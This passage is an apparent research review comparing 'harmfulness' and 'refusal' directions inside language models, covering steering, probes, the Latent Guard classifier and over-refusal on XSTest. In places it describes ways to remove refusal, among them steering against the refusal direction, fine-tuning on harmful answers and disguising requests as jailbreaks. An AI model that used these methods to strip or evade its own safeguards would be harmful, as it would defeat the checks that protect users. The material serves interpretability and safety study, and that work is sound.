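The researchers obtained a harmfulness direction by subtracting one centre from the other at the end of instruction, and a refusal direction by doing the same at the start of reply. Both subtractions mainly compare refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, the same contrast that gave the mixed direction $(4, 3)$ in the toy example. The data are as confounded as before, so any separation between the two directions comes from the choice of token.

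In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2, where it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may use the harmfulness signal to determine whether to refuse, but that the signal is sometimes not enough by itself to cause a refusal.

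This part of the study bears most directly on whether refusal uses harmfulness, and the answer differs by model. The weak results, like any failed intervention, don't rule out such a link, but they aren't isolated. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that adding a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model had an effect on refusal words that disappeared before the output.

### The reply inversion task

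Both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so refusals alone can't show whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different answers. After the request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise.

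For the harmless request "how to kill the lights in my room?", an unsteered model should answer "No", meaning that the request is harmless. If steering along a direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to use the words of a refusal, the answer should stay "No". The table shows the typical pattern in Qwen2 for this test and the corresponding test on harmful requests.

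| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harmfulness direction, added to harmless requests and subtracted from harmful ones | Changes to "Certainly" | Changes to "No" |
| Refusal direction, added to harmless requests and subtracted from harmful ones | Mostly stays "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Steering with the harmfulness direction reverses the model's answer about harm, while steering with the refusal direction makes the model more inclined to refuse without changing that answer. This is evidence that the two directions represent separate properties, even though both cause ordinary refusals. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-3 and with two other wordings of the question in Qwen2. They also tested directions taken from neighbouring tokens, and the one from the end of the instruction changed the answers most.

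One weakness is that "No" is an answer to the question in this task, whereas a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though this should not have made the requests look more dangerous, so the direction seems to favour negative words over affirmative ones in general. A model steered along it might have come to treat the request as harmful and still said "No" because the steering favoured that word.

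The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect on harmful requests in Qwen2 when they confined it to the earlier tokens. The test with both directions confined to those tokens is arguably better evidence than the published comparison. It treats the two directions alike and doesn't directly push the model towards "No" when it answers, and still only the harmfulness direction changes the judgment. It remains unclear, however, whether a direction taken from a template token can have any effect when added to the words of a request.

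The researchers also had to word the question differently for different models, because the models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They attribute this problem to the weaker instruction-following of small models and expect it to disappear in larger ones.

Later work has reproduced only part of the result. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test, in which he matched steering strength and compared the harm direction with random directions. In that test, the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them towards "safe". He therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model.

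### How small is a cosine of 0.1?

In Llama-2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is around 0.1. For two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions, cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama-2's activations have 4,096 entries, so

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016.$$

(The chance figure of 0.012 for OLMo-3, which has the same number of dimensions, is the average size of such a cosine, not its standard deviation.) A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so by this standard the two directions overlap more than chance would predict. The overlap is still slight, since only 1% of one direction's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the other.

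This baseline assumes that activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, so directions computed from them are more likely to be similar by chance. Reblitz-Richardson allowed for this in OLMo-3 by drawing random directions with the same uneven spread as the model's activations. The 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.070, which makes a cosine of 0.1 much less remarkable. At the template token he used for the decision, chance cosines can reach about 0.4, so 0.1 would not stand out. It isn't clear which baseline suits Llama-2, because nobody has measured these thresholds there and the two directions come from different tokens.

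Zhao and colleagues consider a cosine of 0.1 low because new requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while requests it answered averaged −0.14. But 0.1 is about a third of the way from the average for answered requests to the average for refused ones. These averages also compare individual activations with a direction, so they are little help in judging how close two directions should be.

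An average over layers can also hide variation between them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of two newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated in the late layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, without a comparable peak in the middle. Among the five model families the paper examined, the separation before the reply was cleanest in Llama and Gemma. It was less clean in Mistral and also in Qwen, despite its low cosines.

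This overlap may explain the uneven steering results. The harmfulness direction worked best in Llama-3 at layer 9, near the depth where the two directions nearly coincide in Llama-3.1. It was much less effective in Qwen, which has no such peak in similarity. If the older models resemble the newer ones in this respect, some of the 94% refusal in Llama-3 could come from a refusal component inside the "harmfulness" direction. The result would then be weaker evidence about whether a judgment of harm leads to refusal.

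### A classifier built from the harmfulness score

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if its score is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the centres, and it uses activations the model already computes. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. Each cell in the table gives Latent Guard's accuracy first, then Llama Guard's.

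| Requests | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100.0% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful, but the model answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmful, with an added string of text | 100.0% / 100.0% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 41.6% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
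| Harmful, inside a prompt template | 100.0% / 76.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |

The first row is good evidence about over-refusal. The models refused these XSTest prompts even though the prompts' harmfulness scores were mostly on the harmless side, so high harmfulness scores probably did not cause the refusals. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals of harmless requests in Gemma barely show up along the usual mixed direction.

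The second row only partly supports the claim that models internally recognise harmful requests even when they answer them. The score classified nearly all of these requests as harmful in Llama-2, but little more than half in Llama-3 and Qwen2. The grouping test did not show this because it reported averages. Llama-3 and Qwen2 may have answered some harmful requests because they did not represent those requests as harmful.

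The last three rows cover requests disguised to get past refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some disguises lower the refusal score but leave the harmfulness score high, while others can also lower the harmfulness score.

Latent Guard did much worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations with chatbots, it caught 34.0% of unsafe inputs with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama-3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard. The Llama-2 version caught 72.7%, but it also flagged 64.7% of safe inputs as unsafe. On a set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the same set, such as 50 sexual texts, to the harmful group raised these rates to between 83% and 95%.

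The researchers attribute the poor results to the narrow range of their original examples and note that many of the moderation texts aren't clear instructions. That seems plausible, and it suggests Latent Guard could be fixed as a product. But a general representation of harmfulness should not need new examples for every kind of harm. If the score does need them, it may partly measure how closely a text resembles the prompts used to set the centres.

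### Training a model to stop refusing

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, it should be possible to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests without changing the requests' harmfulness scores. To test this, the researchers collected harmful answers by steering a model against its refusal direction, then fine-tuned the model on 50 to 400 pairs of harmful requests and these answers. The model began to answer other harmful requests too, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed, regardless of the number of training pairs.

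The refusal representation was similarly stable after the fine-tuning, so this result is not strong evidence of separation. The researchers computed a new direction from the fine-tuned model's activations at the start of the reply, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the model now answered. Steering along this direction still made the model refuse harmless requests at high rates, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. The most likely explanation is that a small amount of fine-tuning leaves most of a model's activations on the request intact. The training also rewarded only changes in the answers, so it put little pressure on the model to change how it represented the request.

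The new direction comes from subtracting activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones when the model answers both. In the toy example, that subtraction gave $(4, 0)$, or harmfulness alone. Yet steering along the new direction causes refusal, and Zhao and colleagues call it "still a refusal direction". Perhaps the fine-tuned model still computes a refusal signal but no longer acts on it. Or perhaps the start of the reply also carries harmfulness, and adding harmfulness there makes a model refuse. In that case, harmfulness and refusal would be less cleanly divided between the two tokens. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

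### Token position and wording

The choice of token affects how separate harmfulness and refusal look. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. When he took both directions from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977. He discounts the higher figure because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. But Zhao and colleagues' directions also come from overlapping prompts, and the low cosine between them could reflect a general difference between the last word of a request and a template token. The reply inversion task addresses this concern better than any cosine, because it shows that the directions have different effects.

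Follow-up work has mostly kept the distinction but drawn it less sharply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found weak cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal representations, and calls them "partially distinct". Zhao and colleagues present their study as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and acknowledge that harmfulness and refusal could be interleaved.

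Another problem is that the direction labelled "harmfulness" may partly reflect how the prompts are written. The harmful and harmless prompts have the usual differences in wording, and punctuation can also matter at the end of instruction, where the last token is often a full stop or a question mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the token that ended the instruction explained where requests fell along a harm direction built this way. Punctuation is unlikely to explain the reply inversion result, since a direction for question marks would hardly make a model reply that a request could cause harm, but it could account for some of the grouping at the end of instruction.

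It is harder to rule out that the harmfulness direction partly reflects topic. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of several categories of harmful request. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. They then subtracted various harmfulness directions from the model's representations of requests in that category and asked the inversion question. Subtracting the category's own direction changed the model's answer to "No" for every request, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning produced "No" only 32% of the time, and the average of all the categories' directions did so 52% of the time.

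The researchers take this as evidence that models represent different kinds of harm differently. It could also mean that each direction encodes a good deal about its category's subject matter. The same doubt applies to the harm features of Yeo and colleagues.

Reblitz-Richardson reduced such differences by computing his harm direction from pairs of requests with similar wording. In one illustrative pair, the first request asks for help planning how to embezzle an employer's funds without getting caught, and the second asks for help planning how to handle those funds honestly and keep clean records. Both begin "Help me plan how to" and are equally polite, so format and courtesy can't account for much of the difference, though words such as "embezzle" still can.

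Zhao and colleagues do not control for tone in this way, and two of their examples suggest that it might affect the harmfulness score. Among the hateful texts in the OpenAI set, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard gave one of its lowest scores to an antisemitic passage about capitalism, written in the even tone of an essay. It gave one of its highest to an openly abusive post hoping that a natural disaster would kill off "your disgusting atheist kind". But the post may have scored higher because it expresses a wish for people to die. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same hateful content in both tones, which the researchers did not do.

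## What probes for harmfulness detect

A probe can usually separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with few errors when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Researchers disagree about what such a probe detects. Llorente-Saguer (2026) concludes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that harmful intent corresponds to a stable direction in many models. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mostly learn superficial patterns in how prompts are written. Latent Guard performs poorly on text from new sources, which gives some reason to suspect that probes learn superficial patterns.

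### A harm direction in twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer's main tests used models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. In each family he compared the base model, the chat version, and a copy of the chat version whose refusal direction other people had permanently removed. He fitted a direction in each model to 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The new prompts included harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench and harmless prompts from XSTest.

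His best method averaged an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, the method caught 79.7% of harmful prompts.

Both figures can be right because the stricter measure depends on a few high-scoring harmless prompts. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 harmless prompts score below every harmful prompt, and the other 20 score above exactly half of the harmful prompts. The AUROC is then

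$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99.$$

But a filter that is allowed to flag only 10 harmless prompts has to set its threshold among those 20, and it then catches only half of the harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold depended on the seven or eight highest scores among them, and the results are imprecise. In one Qwen2.5 model, the share of harmful prompts caught was 71.8%, with a 95% interval from 45.5% to 84.0%.

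The signal was about as strong in base models as in chat models. Removing refusal changed the AUROC by at most 0.007 in the per-model results (the paper's abstract gives 0.003). So whatever the direction detects, models can represent it without safety training or a working refusal mechanism.

The direction could still represent vocabulary rather than harm. Neither safety training nor the removal of refusal changes the words of a prompt, so a direction that tracked vocabulary would survive both. Llorente-Saguer compared his method with a random direction, which reached AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74, and with the improbability of the text under the model, which reached 0.52 to 0.67. He did not compare it with a classifier that counts words, which is the comparison needed to test this possibility.

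### The direction depends on how it is measured

In three of the four families, the harm directions of the base and chat models lay 17 to 39 degrees apart. But using the base model's direction on the chat model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar result for rotations of up to 35 degrees.

In Gemma-3, by contrast, the base and chat directions were 73 degrees apart, and applying the base direction to the chat model cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 75.1% to 17.5%. A direction fitted to the chat model itself worked well, so the chat model still contained the information, but along a different direction.

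Changing the method within a single model can have as large an effect. For his main results, Llorente-Saguer max-pooled the activations, taking the largest value of each entry across all the tokens in a prompt. In the four chat models, he compared a max-pooled direction with one from the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions. The two were about 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of 0.29), although each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activations it came from. Removing the last-token direction lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 on last-token activations but changed it by at most 0.02 on max-pooled activations.

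Llorente-Saguer takes the angle between the two directions as support for Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. That inference seems too strong, because both directions come from the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and the pooling alone might produce the angle. Max-pooling can take one coordinate from the word "bomb" and the next from "the", so the resulting vector generally isn't an activation the model computes. Elsewhere he concludes more cautiously that a probe finds "a protocol-specific direction rather than a unique computational feature".

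### Accuracy on new datasets

Wang and colleagues probed seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, and was trained on the last token's activations at the last layer for one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes tested on new data were trained with Alpaca as the harmless set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set, which made 14 combinations of model and training data.

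| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy across the 14 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the training datasets | Both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions | Harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy on each of the new datasets. An accuracy near zero means that the probe classified almost every harmful request as harmless, so it had learned a systematic pattern that led to wrong answers on the new data.

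The form of the prompts may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on the training datasets but label AdvBench harmless. Wang and colleagues blame dataset-specific patterns in general but did not test this one.

A badly placed threshold could also produce accuracies near zero. If training puts the threshold at 5, and the harmful prompts in a new dataset all score 4 while the harmless ones score 1, the probe ranks the prompts perfectly but flags none of the harmful ones. That can't be the whole explanation here, because nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Their ranking was therefore poor too, at least around the threshold.

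The word-counting classifier's success on familiar data shows that probes could have relied on vocabulary, but not that these probes did.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a harmless dataset, then tested the probes on the rewritten prompts.

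A probe on Gemma-3-4B, trained with Alpaca as the harmless set, had 24.4% accuracy on cleaned AdvBench. The correct label for every cleaned prompt is "harmless", so the probe wrongly flagged the other 75.6% as harmful. This test doesn't measure how often the probe misses harmful prompts.

The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and structure. The same probe's accuracy rose to 82.7%, so it flagged 17.3% of the paraphrased prompts as harmful. The table converts the published accuracies into the share of harmless prompts flagged.

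| Model | Cleaned AdvBench | The same, paraphrased | Cleaned HarmBench | The same, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes responded to the form of the prompts. A probe that detected only harm would have flagged few prompts in any column. Even with a different harmless training set and two additional harmful ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of cleaned prompts.

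It is less clear how much the probes also responded to content, because the researchers report no test on paraphrased *harmful* prompts. If a probe labelled everything in GPT-4o's phrasing harmless, it would get the paraphrased columns right without detecting content. Some of the cleaned prompts may also not make much sense, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for replacements that sound like the originals and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

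Vocabulary mattered as well. On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Llorente-Saguer | Wang and colleagues, tests on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | AdvBench | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions |
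| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| Activation | Largest values over all tokens, at a selected layer | Last token, last layer |
| Final punctuation | Removed | No removal reported |
| Measure | Ranking, and share caught at 1% false alarms | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |

The training data probably matter most. Llorente-Saguer fitted his directions to AdvBench and tested them on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which also consist largely of instructions to do something harmful. The average AUROC against Alpaca was 0.96 on both. Form and harm were still correlated in these tests, so a direction that partly tracked form would still score almost as well. Wang and colleagues changed the form between training and testing.

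XSTest is a harder case to explain, because Llorente-Saguer's directions worked well on it. They separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.992 for separating AdvBench from Alpaca. Since XSTest is full of alarming words, this is evidence that the directions don't simply respond to such words.

It may have another explanation, though. XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, while the harmful sets are mostly instructions, so form could again help separate them. Length could also help, since the largest value over many tokens tends to be higher than the largest over a few. Llorente-Saguer did not control for form or length.

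Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation from his prompts before fitting any probes, because every harmful AdvBench prompt in his data ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A rule based only on this difference had an AUROC above 0.99, better than his best probe. Wang and colleagues don't mention removing final punctuation, and their probes used the last token, where a full stop would be. Punctuation can't explain all of their results, because the HarmBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's data had no final punctuation, and HarmBench's cleaned prompts produced about as many false alarms in Wang and colleagues' study as AdvBench's did.

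The measure contributes too. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. The layer and classifier seem to matter less. Wang and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers of three models, and accuracy on AdvBench never exceeded 46%. When they replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network, accuracy on cleaned prompts stayed between about 23% and 30%. They did not try max-pooling.

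### What a probe learned and what a model encodes

Wang and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that their probes learned surface cues, but much weaker evidence that the models encode only surface cues. Form, vocabulary and harm varied together in the probes' training data, so the activations could contain a good representation of harm and the probes could still fit the data without using it.

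The researchers accept this distinction. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. They conclude that models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use that understanding. But these prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where a model could classify many prompts correctly from alarming vocabulary alone. Asking the same question about the cleaned prompts or XSTest would have been much more informative.

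They also plotted activations along the dimensions in which they varied most, and found that harmful prompts lay close to their cleaned versions. They infer that the representations depend mainly on structure. That may be true of most of the variation, but a harm direction could lie outside those dimensions. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction was about 82 degrees from the direction along which harmless prompts varied most, so such a plot could easily miss it.

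Training on matched pairs, like those Reblitz-Richardson used for his harm direction, would address the problem better, because form would then not predict the label. Since a probe could still memorise a list of dangerous nouns, the test pairs should come from topics absent from the training data, and a word-counting classifier should be tested on the same pairs. If the probe succeeded and the classifier failed, the activations would contain information about harm beyond form and vocabulary. If the probe failed, the model might still represent harm in another layer or in a way that a linear probe can't detect. Writing polite and rude versions of both requests in each pair would extend the test to tone.

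The closest existing evidence is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes from four model families on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, and the probes clearly outperformed a word-based classifier. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that such probes "only partly" detect anything beyond the words.

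Better training data seem to reduce false alarms. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a classifier on activations for WildGuardMix, a dataset whose harmless prompts include some that imitate attacks. Across four models, the classifier's F1 score on XSTest was 91 to 96 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms, so it isn't directly comparable with a false-alarm rate, and their classifier used every layer. Still, the result suggests that the 40% to 80% false alarms on XSTest came largely from how Wang and colleagues trained their probes.

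### One harm direction or many

A model might represent harm in general, or it might represent fraud, weapons and racial hatred separately. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts of one kind and ten harmless Alpaca prompts, using the same harmless prompts for every probe. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on unseen data.

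They then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions really occupy. A standard decomposition expresses the directions in terms of perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the directions' total squared length lies along each. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount along axis $i$, the effective rank is the smallest number of axes $K$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \ge 0.95.$$

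In all but one layer, $K$ was 1. Taken at face value, this means that 55 kinds of harm share nearly the same direction.

The shared harmless prompts could produce much of this result by themselves. Take the simpler case of a difference in means. If $\mu_k$ is the average activation for harm of kind $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average over all kinds, and $\mu_A$ is the average for the ten Alpaca prompts, then

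$$\mu_k - \mu_A = (\bar\mu - \mu_A) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu).$$

The first bracket is the same for every kind of harm and contains everything that distinguishes the harmful dataset from ten Alpaca prompts, including phrasing. If this shared part has length 5 and each kind of harm adds a perpendicular part of length 1, the shared part accounts for $25/26$, or 96%, of the squared length. That is enough for an effective rank of 1 even though every kind of harm has its own component. Shah and colleagues trained classifiers instead of subtracting means, but a shared baseline can affect classifiers in the same way.

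Other results in the paper also suggest that the common direction does not represent only harm. The words that most strongly activated the weapons probe at one layer included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The data-theft probe at another layer had almost the same list. The researchers also combined all 55 probes to separate HarmBench from school mathematics problems, which should be an easy task. Average accuracy across layers was only 65% for probes that used attention outputs and 60% for probes that used the model's full activations.

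The parts specific to each kind of harm did not form a recognisable pattern either. Clustering the directions gave groups that matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. Ten prompts per kind of harm may be too few to reveal a pattern. Zhao and colleagues found differences between categories with larger samples, though topic could explain them.

Evidence on whether harm occupies a single direction also depends on how a researcher removes that direction. After removing each probe's direction, Shah and colleagues trained new probes that still averaged 87%. Llorente-Saguer removed his max-pooled harm direction and fitted a new one, and the AUROC fell to 0.598 on average. He concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. But he had removed the difference between the two groups' averages, which made those averages identical on the training prompts and left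 little for any linear method to detect. Removing a probe's direction need not equalise the averages, which may explain why Shah and colleagues' new probes did so well. Neither result shows how many harm directions a model uses.

### Where in the network the signal grows

Mohammad and Bayazıt computed a harm direction at every layer, using the last token before the reply. They adjusted the difference in means for the variation among prompts with the same label:

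$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\left(\mu_l^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_l^{\text{harmless}}\right),$$

where $S_l$ describes that variation at layer $l$. The adjustment gives less weight to dimensions in which prompts differ a lot regardless of harm. They then measured the cosine between each prompt's activation and $v_l$.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and ended at 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average. Mistral, OLMo2 and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The researchers interpret this to mean that harmful intent emerges gradually, after earlier layers have processed the surface of the text.

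Other results show that harmful and harmless datasets are separable well before that rise. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, the AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards, while in the fourth, Qwen2.5, it dipped below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Wang and colleagues' probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data at the first layer, where the model has done little beyond looking up the tokens and combining them once. A probe that works this early probably relies on vocabulary or punctuation. On AdvBench, which was new to these probes, accuracy rose from 23–33% at the first layer to 32–46% in the middle layers. The later layers may therefore add something that generalises better, but the gain in these tests was small.

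The scores of Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier also leave only a modest role for depth. These are its F1 scores on WildGuardMix for Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the classifier used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Last token, random directions | 77.2 |
| First token, harm directions at all layers | 80.6 |
| Last token, harm directions at layers 1–10 | 80.4 |
| Last token, harm directions at layers 11–21 | 84.2 |
| Last token, harm directions at layers 22–32 | 84.9 |
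| Last token, harm directions at all layers | 86.3 |

The late layers scored 4.5 points higher than the early ones, but random directions already reached 77.2. The first token's activation can't contain information about the rest of the request, but it predicted the label as well as the last token's did in the early layers. Either the opening word predicts the label very well in this dataset, or something other than the content of the request is raising all of these scores.

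The layer at which the signal first appeared varied by type of prompt. In Llama it was layer 7 on average for jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past refusal, layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the steady rise for jailbreaks to these prompts hiding their intent and revealing it gradually. But that gradual revealing happens over the course of the text, and every layer processes the whole text. If jailbreaks hid their intent well, the signal would also probably appear later for them than for direct requests. An early signal fits better with recognisable jailbreak phrasing, such as an elaborate role-play set-up.

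They also tested whether refusal depends on these directions, using 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused. Removing the harm direction at the layer where the signal rose most steeply, typically layers 14 to 18, cut refusals from 94.5% to 61.0% in Llama and from 93.0% to 58.5% in OLMo2. Removing it at layer 4 or 30 left refusals between 86.5% and 90.5%. These results are better evidence about refusal than any accuracy score, and they suggest that refusal depends on the harm direction mainly in the middle layers.

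Removing this direction, like removing the refusal direction, could take out a refusal signal along with any judgment of harm, so the result doesn't identify what the models were using there. Shah and colleagues removed their common direction from the same Llama model, at five layers between 11 and 24. The share of safe replies to JailbreakBench was 89% before the removal and 91% after it.

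## Directions for politeness, toxicity and persona

The harm directions studied so far came from users' requests. Directions for tone mostly come from text that a model writes, because researchers usually look for them to change a model's style or to stop it from producing insults. A vector that makes a model's replies ruder may not be the one that represents rudeness in a request. Researchers have published directions for politeness, toxicity, evil and assistant-like behaviour, and some of these labels already include harm.

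### From two words to a politeness corpus

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a steering vector made by subtracting a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love", a difference in means with one text in each set. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and with the vector added, it continued with a declaration of love. The vector therefore changed the attitude expressed toward the person as well as the tone. To show a change in tone alone, the steered text would have to be something like a polite rejection.

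The researchers also tested whether steering makes text less toxic. They used openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and scored the continuations automatically with Google's Perspective API. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 for Meta's OPT model and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama-3-8B. Both changes are small, and steering also made OPT's text less fluent.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, started from a corpus of 10,900 texts labelled for politeness. They passed polite and impolite texts through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and through a sparse autoencoder at its sixth layer. For each feature $j$ they compared how often it was active on the tokens of each kind of text:

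$$d_j = f_j^{\text{polite}} - f_j^{\text{impolite}}.$$

For example, a feature active on 30% of polite tokens and 5% of impolite ones scores 0.25, while one active on 60% of each scores zero. The researchers kept the features with the largest differences and amplified them while the model generated text. Another language model then judged whether the continuations were polite.

| | Impolite continuations of polite openings | Polite continuations of impolite openings |
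|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Weaker steering | 23.4% | 10.3% |
| Stronger steering | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| Fine-tuning instead of steering | 8.1% | 19.4% |

GPT-2 evidently has features that affect how polite its output is, and it is easier to make rude than polite. Stronger steering made the text less natural. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is according to another model, rose from 15.4 at the weaker setting to 34.8 at the stronger one.

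The politeness test did not measure harm, but the paper's examples of steering for sentiment suggest that politeness and harmfulness could change together. Without steering, the model continued "I want to know" with a remark about how successful a team was. When the researchers steered it strongly towards negative sentiment, it produced a string of insults. The same kind of steering turned a sentence about financial aid into an obscene wish that people would die. The researchers had selected the features only for negative sentiment, but the output became cruder in tone and more hostile in content.

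GPT-2 was never trained to refuse, so experiments on it can't show whether politeness affects refusal. Chen and colleagues also ran an exploratory refusal test on Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing features associated with caution lowered the refusal rate from 75% to 40% on 20 prompts. Repeating that test with politeness features and more prompts would have addressed the question directly.

### What a toxicity label measures

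"Toxic" can describe a rude manner, harmful content, or both. Suppose a scorer gives any rude or disrespectful comment a high toxicity score, regardless of its consequences. The polite letter asking a pensioner for her PIN would then get a low score, and the demand to fix a "goddamn spreadsheet" would get a high one. A direction trained on such scores would therefore track incivility. Turner and colleagues didn't derive their vector from such scores, and used Perspective only to evaluate the output. But their result still shows only that the steered text was less toxic by Perspective's measure.

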